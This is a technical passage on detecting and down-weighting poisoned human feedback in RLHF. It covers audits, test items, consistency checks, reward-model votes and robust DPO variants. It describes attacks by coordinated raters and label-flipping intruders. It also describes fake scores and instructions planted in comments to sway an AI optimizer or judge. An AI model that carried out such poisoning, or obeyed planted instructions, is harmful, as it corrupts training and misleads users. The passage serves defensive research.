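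Audited labels are better evidence than other people's opinions, so they also justify a lighter prior. With a prior of 1.6 agreements and 0.4 disagreements, the two scores become 0.13 and 0.90. Weighting ratings by these scores would cut the hostile raters' share of the total weight on the topic to 18%. Real ratings on a topic cover many differently worded answers, so the team first has to work out which answers make the same claim.

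### Sending audits where they matter

Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, developed a method called ATLAS for deciding which labels in a large dataset an expert should check. It divides the data into groups and predicts the share of wrong labels, e, in each. It then picks a group with a probability proportional to

(number of unaudited labels) × √(e(1 − e)),

while choosing a fixed share of audits at random from all the remaining labels. On 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, it needed a median of 603 audits to estimate the error rate to within two percentage points, compared with 814 when it chose at random. On a text dataset the figures were 281 and 293. Lin and colleagues note that the method gains little when the groups are much alike.

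Unchanged, this rule would hardly help on the example topic. Even if the team correctly predicted that 60% of the labels there were wrong, against 16% elsewhere, the topic would get only 1.3% of the directed audits instead of 1%. The rule is meant to estimate the overall error rate, which such a small topic barely affects. ATLAS can also weight errors by how much they matter. If errors on this topic counted ten times as much as others, the topic would start with about 12% of the directed audits.

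A simpler plan is to pick 100 topics that are small, growing quickly or risky, and audit 20 ratings on each. Small topics have few honest ratings to oppose an attack, and the 600 hostile ratings would have made the example topic grow suddenly. If the team investigated any topic with at least eight failures in 20, it would catch an attack that made 60% of ratings false about 98% of the time. A normal topic with 16% errors would trigger an investigation less than 1% of the time, but a difficult one with 30% honest errors would do so 23% of the time. The team should therefore finish investigating before it lowers any rater's trust score.

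The team could add 1,000 audits chosen at random from all feedback to these 2,000 and still spend less than on the 5% audit. The random audits catch attacks on topics nobody thought to watch, and attackers can't avoid them by learning how the team picks topics. The team should also choose every audit after the ratings are in, so that raters can't be honest only on the items being checked.

Directed audits make the feedback look worse than it is unless the team corrects for how it chose which ratings to audit. For example, if it audits half of the ratings on the attacked topic and 1% of the rest, the raw failure rate would be about 31%. Counting each audited rating on the topic twice and every other audited rating 100 times lowers the estimate to the true rate of 16%.

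Targeting can save a lot of work, as an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) suggests. A model that checks computer programs improved more from 150 correct labels for programs it had selected than from 1,500 labels for random programs, with scores of 0.617 and 0.595. The equivalent for feedback would be to audit answers that score highly under a reward model trained on the new ratings. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026), on reinforcement learning with an unreliable automatic check, recommends estimating the benefit of auditing each label and starting with the largest. By that standard, a claim that decides 1,000 ratings should be among the first audited.

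### Who does the auditing

Auditors disagree too. *Loyal Agents* (2026) used three independent annotators to check training scenarios for AI agents and a fourth to settle disagreements. Agreement ranged from 71% to 100%, depending on the question. If each auditor is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 97% of the time. Using three auditors triples the cost, which is worthwhile for a claim that decides hundreds of ratings, but usually not for a single rating in a random sample. Auditors should record their sources, because three who all read the same false web page will make the same mistake.

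Auditors should not see the original rating or who gave it. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) provides a good model for the audit form. Its annotators saw the prompt, a reference answer and two anonymous responses, but not which response the automatic scorer preferred. They considered style only when the responses were equally correct, and they could answer "tie" or say that they couldn't judge. Without those two options, auditors would have to guess on unclear items, and wrong guesses would lower honest raters' trust scores.

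Specialists' time is the scarcest resource, and two methods can reduce how much of it an audit needs. *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations* (2016) arranges workers in layers under a supervisor, but a hostile worker in an upper layer could damage the scores of many honest people. *AURA* (2026) has an AI model judge every pair and estimates where people would disagree with it, so that people can review the doubtful cases. However, an AI judge trained on the same feedback may have learned the planted claim and may confidently approve it. The judge should therefore be a model that was never trained on the feedback under review, and people should still check some of the cases where it seems certain.

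### Questions of taste

An auditor can check a factual label, such as whether a company made a profit, but can't check whether a user was right to prefer a warmer tone. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters, who can extend the AI company's own judgement, provide evidence, or have authority of their own as representatives of the public. The table applies these roles to audits, with evidence split into facts and opinions.

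| Rater's role | Example question | What an audit can use |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the company's judgement | Which answer follows our policy better? | The company's own label |
| Evidence about a fact | Which answer is true? | Documents and specialists |
| Evidence about public opinion | Would most people find this offensive? | A survey of a representative group |
| Authority | Which answer should the model give? | Checks that the rater is eligible and voted only once |

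Coyne recommends collecting a separate rating for each part of a judgement instead of one combined rating. A team could ask auditors only whether an answer is accurate, without reviewing people's preferences about its tone.

To look for manipulation on a question of taste, the team can ask a random sample of users to compare the same answers. If 70 of 100 users prefer the shorter answer but it wins only 40% of the ratings, the gap is too large to be due to chance. The gap doesn't prove an attack, since people who volunteer ratings may differ from those who don't, and it doesn't identify any hostile accounts.

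The choice of auditors also has a large effect. *A Data Prism* (2017) proves that a few verified preferences from one group can be enough to recover the rest of that group's preferences from a large mixed dataset, even when the group supplied only a small part of it. A team that has its own employees audit ratings on matters of taste could therefore end up training the model to suit their preferences.

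### Test items with known answers

A company can mix questions with known answers into the normal work of paid annotators. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend questions that have a clear answer and look like all the others. They suggest choosing the response pairs on which a reward model is most certain and having experts check them. With 90 annotators, such questions separated accurate from inaccurate workers better than questions containing an instruction such as "Please select the first option".

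However, clear items are often easy, and *How Many Workers to Ask?* (2014) found very little difference between good and bad workers on easy tasks. An attacker who lies only on one topic will also pass every test on other topics. Test items therefore need to cover the topics at risk, and experts need to supply the answers for those items, because a poisoned reward model could assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

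*The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test items should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. An annotator who ranks 800 prompts would get 28 test items, but a user who gives five ratings would get about two, which is too few to tell a liar from someone who made a mistake. A company could also test ordinary users only by inviting them to make separate comparisons.

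Annotators who compare notes can also identify test items, because these recur while most ordinary items don't. If each annotator sees 28 test items from a pool of 100, any two will have about eight in common. With a pool of 5,000, most pairs will have none. The company can also show some ordinary items to several people, so that repetition no longer reveals which items are tests. CrowdFlower, the crowdwork platform used for *SemStyle* (2018), never showed a worker the same test item twice, which limited how much each worker could do.

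*SemStyle* followed the platform's advice and added test items from questions on which all three annotators had agreed. This is reasonable for image captions but dangerous on an attacked topic. If 60% of the topic's ratings are hostile, three random ratings will all be false 22% of the time and all be true 6% of the time. About 77% of the unanimous answers added to the test would then be wrong, and honest annotators would fail it. *SemStyle* also revised or removed test items that workers consistently got wrong, and a coordinated group could use such a rule to remove correct items. Audited labels are a safer source of new test items, as long as the company retires each one after a few uses.

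## Checking feedback against the content it judges

No team can audit 100,000 ratings a week by hand, so it needs a faster way to find the ones an expert should review. Consistency checks automatically compare each rating with something else in the record: the rater's own words, the prompt, another model's assessment, ratings of similar answers, or the rater's earlier judgement of the same item. A mismatch can be a sign of poisoning, but honest feedback contains many mismatches too.

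### Why most flags are wrong

A check that catches 90% of poisoned ratings and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones would flag 540 of the 600 poisoned ratings in the example week and 4,970 of the 99,400 honest ones. About one in ten flagged ratings would be poisoned. That proportion depends heavily on how the team uses the check.

| Use of the check | Poisoned ratings flagged | Honest ratings flagged | Flags that are right |
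|---|---|---|---|
| On all 100,000 ratings | 540 | 4,970 | 10% |
| On the attacked topic only | 540 | 20 | 96% |
| On all ratings, flagging only where two such checks agree | 486 | 249 | 66% |

The second row assumes that the team already knows which topic is under attack and that the check works as well on that topic as on others. The topic audits in the previous section can reveal which topic it is. The third row assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If both misread sarcasm, they would flag many of the same honest ratings.

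A catch rate of 90% may also be optimistic. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) tested several detectors on poisoned preference pairs for models that generate images. When the detectors based on reward scores flagged 5% of clean pairs, they caught at most 8.6% of the poisoned ones. At those rates, the example week would produce about 5,000 flags, of which 52 would be correct. The poisoned pairs were optimised for the attack, so false ratings of text may be easier to catch.

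### The rating and the user's own words

The simplest check compares a rating with the user's comment or next message. A thumbs up doesn't fit a reply such as "no, that's the wrong year". A language model can sort replies into satisfied, dissatisfied and neither, and a program can then flag ratings that contradict them.

This check works best against an intruder who edits stored labels. Suppose the intruder flips 200 of the 400 honest ratings on a topic, and one rating in ten has a comment. About 20 of the 40 comments would then contradict their ratings, which is too many to be chance. An intruder who also rewrote the comments would avoid these contradictions, but would have to make many more changes without anyone noticing.

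The check is much weaker against a hostile user, who controls both the rating and the comment and can add "thanks, exactly right" to every false approval. The user can also leave no comment, as most satisfied users do. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025), researchers labelled the feedback in users' messages from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Negative feedback was frequent in later messages, but positive feedback was rare. The researchers labelled the messages by hand because automatic detection was more accurate for some types of feedback than for others, and a company that automated the check would have the same problem.

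Honest ratings also often don't match the answer they are attached to. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), on a chatbot system in commercial use, reports that when the model asks a useful clarifying question, users often give the thumbs up to the final answer instead of the question. Models trained to predict thumbs also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. A team should therefore compare each rating with the whole conversation, not just the nearest message. It should also measure how often ratings normally contradict the content for each kind of use, because the balance of positive and negative ratings differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation.

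### Answers that the prompt dictated

A second check looks for approved answers that the prompt dictated, as in the coin-flip attack.

One possible measure comes from Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, which compares methods for cleaning preference data. It is the ratio

(perplexity of the answer given the prompt) / (perplexity of the answer alone),

where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model has to choose between at each step. Suppose the false sentence in a coin-flip prompt has 20 words and a perplexity of 30 by itself. GPT-5 gave the false sentence in 43% of coin flips, which corresponds to a perplexity of 0.43^(−1/20), or 1.04, and a ratio of 0.03. If the same sentence had a perplexity of 6 after an ordinary question, the ratio would be 0.20. A threshold between the two would catch the dictated answer.

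The ratio is usually used to find instructions so easy that the model learns nothing from them, and it was not designed to catch attackers. Yeh and Li found that removing pairs based on the ratio made the trained model's answers worse on all four of their datasets, so it is unsuitable as a general filter.

Honest requests for translations, corrections and summaries also produce low ratios. A more precise test would check whether the approved answer makes a claim about the world that entered the conversation only through the user. This would also cover an attacker who introduces the claim several messages earlier, in different words or in an uploaded document. It would still flag many honest people who approve a summary of their own report. They are judging whether the summary matches the report, so their approval is only weak evidence that the report is true. A team can therefore use such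 ratings as evidence about summarising but not about facts.

### A vote among reward models

A third check compares ratings with other models' judgments of which answer is better and flags the ratings that disagree. The broadest test of this approach is Yeh and Li's benchmark, PrefCleanBench, which covers 13 cleaning methods and four public preference datasets. For each combination, Yeh and Li trained Llama3-8B with DPO on the cleaned data, then scored its answers with a reward model not used in the cleaning. The table shows the average scores for some of the methods.

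| Cleaning method | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs if GPT-4o disagrees with the label | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Remove pairs if all six reward models disagree | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| Remove pairs if most of the six disagree | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Swap the label if most of the six disagree | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

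Removing pairs by majority vote gave the best score on every dataset and always beat swapping their labels. Yeh and Li examined 50 of the pairs that the majority flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a greeting or a request to describe products without giving any information about them. Swapping the label cannot fix a poor prompt, and some of the flagged labels were already correct.

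On PKU-SafeRLHF, the unanimous rule, which removes pairs that all six models reject, roughly halved the score, while the majority rule, which removes pairs that most of them reject, raised it by a third. Label quality doesn't easily explain this, because the majority rule removes every pair that the unanimous rule does, and more. The difference suggests that scores may vary a lot between training runs. The majority rule also did badly in some settings, such as with another training loss, CPO, where it lowered the HelpSteer2 score from 6.9 to 4.3.

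Better scores after cleaning don't prove that a method found false labels. One of the 13 methods ignored the labels and kept only the 6,000 prompts with the most topic tags, yet it raised the score from 6.0 to 6.7 on Anthropic-HH and from 6.3 to 7.0 on PKU-SafeRLHF. Yeh and Li acknowledge that, without known correct labels, they could not measure how many bad pairs each method caught or how many good ones it flagged. They tested ordinary datasets without planted poison, so the benchmark is evidence about noisy feedback rather than attacks.

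A team could instead train the checking models on its own feedback. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models together and has each one select training data for the other. With 40% noise in the labels, this raised the score on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, by up to 9.94 points. On the attacked topic in the example, however, 60% of the labels support the same false claim, so both models would probably learn it.

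Models from outside the company avoid that problem but may share other errors. If five judges are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority is right 94% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is no more accurate than one judge. Six public reward models trained on similar data could be closer to the second case.

### How often AI judges disagree with honest people

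A general AI judge can give reasons for its verdicts, which helps reviewers, but it often disagrees with people. In tests of *AURA*, the method described earlier for finding an AI judge's doubtful verdicts, GPT-5.4 agreed with the human preference in 63.9% of the 2,949 comparisons of answers to coding questions. At that rate, a team that flagged every disagreement would flag about 35,900 of the 99,400 honest ratings in the example, about seven times as many as a check with a 5% false-positive rate.

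AURA improves the judge's verdicts by using a small number of human labels to learn where the judge tends to be wrong. It represents each comparison by the difference between a reward model's internal representations of the two answers. When a person confirms or corrects a verdict, AURA adjusts its confidence in the judge's verdicts on similar comparisons. With about 101 human labels, agreement rose from 63.9% to 67.2%. Four standard methods lowered agreement even with 590 labels. For a much weaker judge, Qwen2.5-7B, about 279 labels raised agreement from 53.7% to 77.7%, although the result varied by almost ten points between runs.

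Most of AURA's benefit seems to depend on passing evidence between similar comparisons. In a test with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the full method raised agreement from 63.6% to 66.9%, but without that step agreement fell to 53% or lower. Selecting which verdicts people check, instead of picking them at random, added only half a point. The human labels have to come from auditors, because labels from the suspected users would make AURA treat the judge as reliable whenever it agreed with the attackers.

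Some disagreements arise because users have information the judge lacks. Someone who runs a piece of code learns whether it works, but the judge may have only the text. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared answers produced with and without user feedback. An AI judge tended to prefer the ones produced without it, even though it could tell an original answer from a slightly damaged copy. A team that filtered ratings with such a judge could lose the feedback that taught its model something new.

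A team can reduce false positives by flagging only clear and repeated disagreement. AI judges also tend to favour an answer because of its position. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* describes how DeepSeek dealt with both problems when it used a model to create preference pairs. It asked for four judgements of each pair with the answers in random order, averaged the scores and kept only pairs whose average scores differed by more than one point. The same procedure would make a check on human ratings more cautious, but it would miss poisoned ratings on pairs with close scores.

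### Looking inside the reward model

A reward model's score combines everything the model has learned to reward or penalize, so a pair can score well overall while teaching something unsafe. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to isolate the safety-related part using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

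1. They trained a reward model on about 102,000 preference pairs, mainly about safety, and a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features on its internal activity.
2. They looked for features that were much more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse.
3. GPT-4o rated how relevant these features were to safety, and the researchers kept 32 of them.
4. They gave each answer a score equal to the activity of its safe features minus that of its unsafe ones, divided by its length. The score of a pair was the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's.

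Removing the 4% of pairs with the lowest scores raised a 1-billion-parameter reward model's result on a safety test from 92.3 to 94.2, and a 3-billion-parameter model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing the same number of pairs at random gave 93.0 for the smaller model and 94.3 for the larger. Removing more than 4% helped less, probably because it also discarded rare but informative pairs.

Attackers can use the same scores. When Shi and colleagues flipped the 0.5% of pairs with the highest scores, the smaller model's safety result fell from 92.3 to 83.1, while its result on general chat barely changed. An intruder with access to the company's data could do this without a general benchmark revealing it.

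The paper reports poisoning and cleaning as separate experiments, but its formula suggests how to combine them. Flipping a label reverses the sign of the pair's score. If the team scored the altered data with a reward model trained before the attack, the pairs an intruder had picked for their high scores would move to the bottom of the list. A model trained on the poisoned data might not show this as clearly. The method also covers only subjects for which the team has found features, and the 32 safety features don't cover false statements about a company's profits.

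### Ratings of near-identical answers

A fourth check groups answers that make the same claim and compares their ratings. It can reveal a single odd rating among many, or a fall in an answer's approval from 95% last month to 40% now, but it cannot show which ratings are right. In the example, a rule that flagged the minority would flag the 400 honest ratings.

The grouping can go wrong because programs usually measure similarity by turning each text into a list of numbers, and "profits rose 12%" and "profits fell 12%" can produce very similar lists. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find similar prompts in a dataset of harm ratings. Of the seven pairs it found, four differed in ways that should have changed the rating. A language model should therefore confirm that two answers make the same claim before the team compares their ratings.

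A related check is whether all the items one account has rated make sense together. *SemanticShield* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) develops this check for recommender systems, where attackers create fake users to promote particular products. The first stage uses only behaviour, flagging users whose ratings are unusually similar to another user's and users who concentrate on unpopular items. The second stage gives a language model the titles and descriptions of everything a flagged user has rated, and uses it to judge whether a real person is likely to have chosen those items.

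Li and colleagues tested this on film, news and clothing datasets, with one fake user for every hundred real ones. A small model they trained for the task found 99.4% to 100% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 0.07% to 0.51% of real users, depending on the dataset. Llama-3-70B, without special training, found 86% to 93% and wrongly flagged 0.7% to 2.3%. The small model also found at least 96.7% of the fakes from two kinds of attack it had not seen in training.

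These rates are far better than the 90% and 5% assumed earlier, and they change the base-rate calculation. With a false-positive rate of 0.07%, about 93% of the flagged accounts would be fake, and with 0.51%, about two-thirds would be. In the example, only 60 of 20,000 accounts are hostile, so a 0.51% rate would also flag 102 honest accounts.

The method has less evidence to use in chat feedback. People in the film dataset had rated 166 films on average, and each fake user had about as many ratings. The example's honest users average only five ratings a week. The fake histories also came from attack programs that chose items to influence the recommender. Attackers who use AI agents could hide the target topic among ordinary questions.

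### Asking the same person twice

For paid annotators, a fifth check shows the same item again later, with the answers in reverse order or the prompt reworded. It catches someone who always clicks on the left, because that person contradicts themselves every time the order changes. If honest raters are right 84% of the time and make independent mistakes, they contradict themselves about 27% of the time, so an honest rater would do so in four out of four repeats only about once in 200 cases. Random clicking is harder to detect because it produces contradictions half the time, and distinguishing 50% from 27% takes about 20 repeats, which is too many for ordinary users.

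Real annotators contradict themselves often enough to make this check difficult to interpret. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the ratings that the same person gave to pairs of very similar items on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations with chatbots, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs. In PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the ratings differed by at least that much in 240 of 673 pairs.

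Some of these contradictions involved items that nobody would have a firm opinion about. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. On a more serious matter, one person gave a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems a harm score of 100, and an equivalent request in different words a score of 0. When prompts were reworded without changing their meaning, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

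Removing inconsistent raters also changes the result. The more consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, and filtering out the inconsistent ones reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether the filtered ratings would train a better reward model. The raters removed may also differ from those kept in other ways, which affects whose feedback counts.

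The main problem in detecting poisoned ratings is that a determined liar can be more consistent than an honest person. An attacker who approves every answer containing the false claim will approve it again however the team words the prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues point out a similar limit for honest raters, since someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" will pass every repeated check while judging something other than what the company intended.

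Repeated questions could still reveal that an annotator's account has been sold. A buyer wouldn't know how the original owner had judged close questions of taste, and so would contradict those earlier ratings more often than the owner did. The team would first need to know how often the owner usually contradicted their own ratings, because honest people vary a lot in how consistent they are.

### Comments that give the judge instructions

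An AI judge that reads prompts and comments also reads whatever an attacker has written in them. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) studied a similar weakness in automatic prompt optimization, where a language model repeatedly rewrites a chatbot's standing instructions after reading batches of user queries, the chatbot's answers and a score for each answer. This process does not train the chatbot's parameters, but false feedback can still change its behaviour.

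In their tests, GPT-4.1 was both the chatbot and the optimizer for 50 rounds, using harmful queries. The researchers measured how much the success rate of harmful test requests rose from its starting level of 7% or 8%.

| Attack or defence | Largest change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Harmful queries with honest scores for helpfulness | −2 |
| Scores for harmfulness presented as scores for helpfulness | +48 |
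| Fake scores written inside the queries | +23 |
| The same, with only 10% of queries coming from the harmful set | +10 |
| Fake scores in all queries, with each query clearly marked as user text | +7 |

The third attack required no access to the real scores. The attacker added fake feedback to the text of each query, with a high score if the query was likely to produce a harmful answer and a low score otherwise. The optimizer apparently treated this text as real feedback. Adding markers to show the optimizer where each query began and ended removed most of the effect without lowering helpfulness scores. Zhao and colleagues ran each test once, so the exact differences are uncertain.

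The same trick could work on a judge that checks ratings. A user might end a comment by claiming that experts have verified the answer and telling the judge to mark the rating as consistent. Clearly marking user text would help here too, provided the company's software removes any copies of the markers from that text. The team can also run the judge twice, with and without the comment. If the verdict changes, a person should read the comment, because it may contain either an instruction or a real reason.

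Zhao and colleagues also suggest scoring answers with several independent measures and flagging large differences between the scores, but they leave this for future work. It would make sense to include at least one measure that does not take the user's comments as input, so that instructions in a comment could not influence every score.

### Consistent lies and unfamiliar truths

An attacker who knew about all five checks could still pass them. He could ask plain questions about the company's finances, wait for the model to make the false claim unprompted, approve it with a matching comment and give the same verdict whenever the question returned. If the model made the false claim in one in 20 of its answers, he would need about 12,000 questions to collect 600 approvals, compared with about 1,400 using coin flips at GPT-5's rate. His record would contain no contradictions, so only a judge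 with accurate information about the company could flag his approvals. On an obscure subject, there may be no model with that information.

New facts cause the opposite problem. In the second of the two identical weeks, 600 honest ratings correct the model. If the company had revised its published accounts that Monday, every reward model trained before then would score the old figure higher, so a vote among them would flag all 600 corrections and pass the 400 hostile ratings.

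A judge that could search for recent documents and answer that it can't tell would handle some of these cases. The team should compare the date of each rating with the dates of the judge's sources, because an older source cannot refute a claim about a later event. If many flags concern the same claim, the team should audit that claim. Until then, the team should at most lower the weight of the flagged ratings in training.

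## Down-weighting suspect feedback during training

Trust scores and consistency checks flag suspect ratings, many of which are honest. During training, the team can delete the flagged ratings or make them count for less. It can also ignore the flags and change how the model learns from all ratings.

| Choice | What the team needs to know | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Delete suspect ratings | Which ratings are suspect | Losing honest ratings entirely |
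| Down-weight them | Which ratings are suspect, and how strongly | Leaving attackers some influence |
| Correct for an assumed flip rate | The share of labels that are false | Strengthening an attack if the assumed share is wrong |
| Limit what any rating can do | The largest number of false labels, K | Losing informative ratings when nobody is attacking |

### Weights in the loss

The weighted loss multiplies each rating's term by its weight and divides by the total weight:

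L(θ) = Σ w_i ℓ_i(θ) / Σ w_i.

Training handles ratings in small groups, and the divisor should reflect the average weight across the whole dataset, as it did in tests by Yang and colleagues. Dividing by each group's own total weight would let a group made up entirely of suspect ratings train the model at full strength.

Suppose the team uses the check from the previous section, which catches 90% of poisoned ratings and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On the attacked topic, it flags 540 of the 600 hostile ratings and 20 of the 400 honest ones. If flagged ratings have a weight of 0.1 and the rest have a weight of 1, the hostile ratings have a total weight of 60 + 54 = 114 and the honest ones 380 + 2 = 382. The attackers' share of the total weight on the topic falls from 60% to about 23%.

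| Weight on flagged ratings | Attackers' share of the topic | Accurate answer's lead, in points | Effective sample size, whole week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no defence) | 60% | −0.4 | 100,000 |
| 0.5 | 46% | 0.2 | 98,600 |
| 0.1 | 23% | 1.2 | 95,500 |
| 0 (deletion) | 14% | 1.8 | 94,500 |

Deletion works best on the attacked topic, but the check also flags 4,950 honest ratings on other topics. Over the whole week, only a tenth of the flagged ratings are hostile. If honest raters are right 84% of the time, a flagged rating is right about 76% of the time. The usual rule for combining independent votes is to weight each one by the logarithm of its odds of being right, which gives a flagged rating about 0.7 times the weight of an unflagged one. On the attacked topic, however, 96% of the flagged ratings are hostile, so flagged ratings there should get no weight.

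A team could start with a weight of 0.7 when flags are scattered and use 0.1 or less on topics that fail an audit. It should choose the lower weight when a false claim could hurt someone, because trusting a liar usually does more harm than doubting an honest rater.

Down-weighting only changes the balance between ratings that disagree. If attackers are the only people rating a topic, giving all their ratings a weight of 0.1 still leaves them with 100% of the total weight. The model learns their false claims more slowly, but there are no honest ratings to counteract them.

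### The cost in learning speed

Effective sample size shows how much information the team gives up. In the example, 94,490 ratings keep a weight of 1 and 5,510 get 0.1. The weights add up to 95,041 and their squares to 94,545, so the effective sample size is

95,041² / 94,545 ≈ 95,500.

The week's feedback is worth about 4,500 fewer ratings. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues) uses a bound for clean data in which the squared error of the learned rewards is inversely proportional to the number of ratings. By that measure, the squared error rises by a little under 5%. The team could make up the loss by collecting feedback for about eight more hours.

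Down-weighting loses much more information when the check is less accurate. The AI judge in the previous section would flag about 35,900 honest ratings. If it also caught 540 hostile ones, a weight of 0.1 would reduce the effective sample size to about 70,700. The team would then need ten days to collect the information it would otherwise collect in seven.

Effective sample size also counts poisoned ratings, so a drop doesn't always mean that useful information was lost. On the attacked topic it falls from 1,000 to about 550, but for the honest ratings alone it falls only from 400 to 384. It also measures only random error, so it doesn't show the harm done if the honest ratings that lose weight share a view that the remaining ones lack.

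### Letting training find the outliers

Some methods estimate which labels are false while the model trains, so they don't need a list of suspects. R3M, the method that Bukharin and colleagues developed, adds a number δ_i to the Bradley-Terry formula for each preference pair:

P(label i) = σ(r_w − r_l + δ_i).

A large δ_i can account for a label that contradicts the scores without changing the scores themselves. To keep most of these numbers at zero, R3M adds λ|δ_i| to the loss, with λ between 0 and 1. The best value at each step is

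δ_i = max(0, log(1/λ − 1) − (r_w − r_l)).

Substituting this into the loss shows that no label can pull on the scores with a force greater than λ. With λ = 0.6, a flipped label that the model contradicts by three points pulls with a force of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.95. A smaller λ would weaken that pull further, but a λ below 0.5 also limits some labels that the model agrees with. R3M therefore mostly reduces the influence of outliers rather than eliminating it.

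Bukharin and colleagues compared R3M with plain DPO and with deletion on Llama-2 7B. For deletion, they trained a model on all the data, removed pairs whose learned reward difference was too small, and trained again, which doubled the training compute. Claude 3 Sonnet compared each model's answers with those of the model before preference training.

| Method | Wins in dialogue | Wins in summarization |
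|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 57.2% | 60.0% |
| Deletion | 53.3% | 63.2% |
| R3M | 63.5% | 62.3% |

The dialogue results for R3M and plain DPO varied by three to four points between runs, so the size of that gain is uncertain. These datasets also contained no planted poison. R3M still outperformed DPO when the researchers randomly flipped up to 20% of the labels. In simulated robot tasks, they flipped the labels on the pairs with the clearest right answers. R3M beat standard training when 12.5% or 25% of pairs were flipped, but not consistently at 6.25%.

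The paper also proves that the learned rewards approach the true ones if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset. That condition fails when attackers supply a constant share of the ratings on a topic. The proof also uses such a large penalty that every δ_i would be zero, which turns R3M into ordinary Bradley-Terry training. The case for preferring R3M therefore depends on the experiments.

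### A reliability weight for each comparison

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, use the Crowd-BT formula described earlier, but with a weight for each comparison instead of each rater. If p is the model's probability that the label is right, then

P(label i) = w_i · p + (1 − w_i) · (1 − p).

These weights mean something different from those in the weighted loss. Here a weight of 1 means full trust in the label, ½ makes the label uninformative and 0 reverses it.

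The method adds a penalty for distrust, measured by u = −log w. The penalty is λu − u²/(2a) until u reaches aλ, and stays at aλ²/2 after that. Full trust costs nothing, and even a complete reversal has a limited cost. Training alternates between updating the model by DPO and updating the weights:

1. Divide each label's lead in the model's scores by a robust measure of how widely the leads vary, and calculate p from the result. Without this step, the method would flag more and more labels as the scores spread out during training.
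2. Set m = 2p − 1, which is negative when the model disagrees with the label.
3. If m is zero or positive, set the weight to 1.
4. Otherwise calculate v = λ + (log w_old)/a, replacing a negative result with zero, and set the new weight to the smaller of 1 and v(1 − m) / (2|m|(1 + v)).

With the settings Luo and colleagues used for a language model, a label whose standardised lead is −2 starts with a weight of 0.66, which settles near 0.64. Even the most strongly contradicted labels stay above 0.54, so the method never reverses them. This avoids the trick described earlier, in which an attacker earns negative trust and then rates truthfully so that the system learns the opposite.

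A single label gives limited evidence of whether someone flipped it, even to a team that knows the answers' true scores. If half of all labels are flipped and the better answer leads by d points, the team's best guess about whether a label was flipped is wrong with probability 1/(1 + e^|d|), which is 27% for a one-point lead and 5% for a three-point lead.

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 19,852 comparisons, some with randomly flipped labels. They used a reward model to compare this model's answers with those of a model trained by DPO on the original labels. A score of 50% means the two did equally well.

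| Training method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Provably robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

PLC-DPO, another recent method, did about as well as reliability weighting. Part of its gain probably comes from giving less weight to difficult or unclear comparisons, and finding flipped labels doesn't seem to be the main source. It flagged only 30–31% of the flipped labels, along with 11–13% of the correct ones, and it scored 52.8% even when the researchers flipped none.

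It helped much less against systematic errors. In simulations where the flips depended on a feature unrelated to the true preference, the error in the learned direction fell only from 0.591 with DPO to 0.566, while with correct labels it was 0.153. These flips resemble an attack on one subject more than random flips do.

R3M and reliability weighting both treat labels that contradict the model as suspect, which is dangerous when attackers are the majority. On the example topic, the best-fitting scores put the false answer ahead by 0.41 points. An honest label then has a loss of 0.92 and a hostile one a loss of 0.51, so a method that used only this topic's labels would flag the honest ones first. Training on other topics may correct this, but audited labels are a safer source of weights.

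### Correcting for an assumed flip rate

Provably robust DPO, proposed by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan in 2024, doesn't try to find false labels. It assumes that each label has the same probability ε of being flipped, with ε below one half, and changes the loss to cancel the average effect. Let z be the labelled winner's lead and ℓ(z) the usual DPO loss. As Yang and colleagues give it, the corrected loss is

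ℓ'(z) = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) − ε · ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε).

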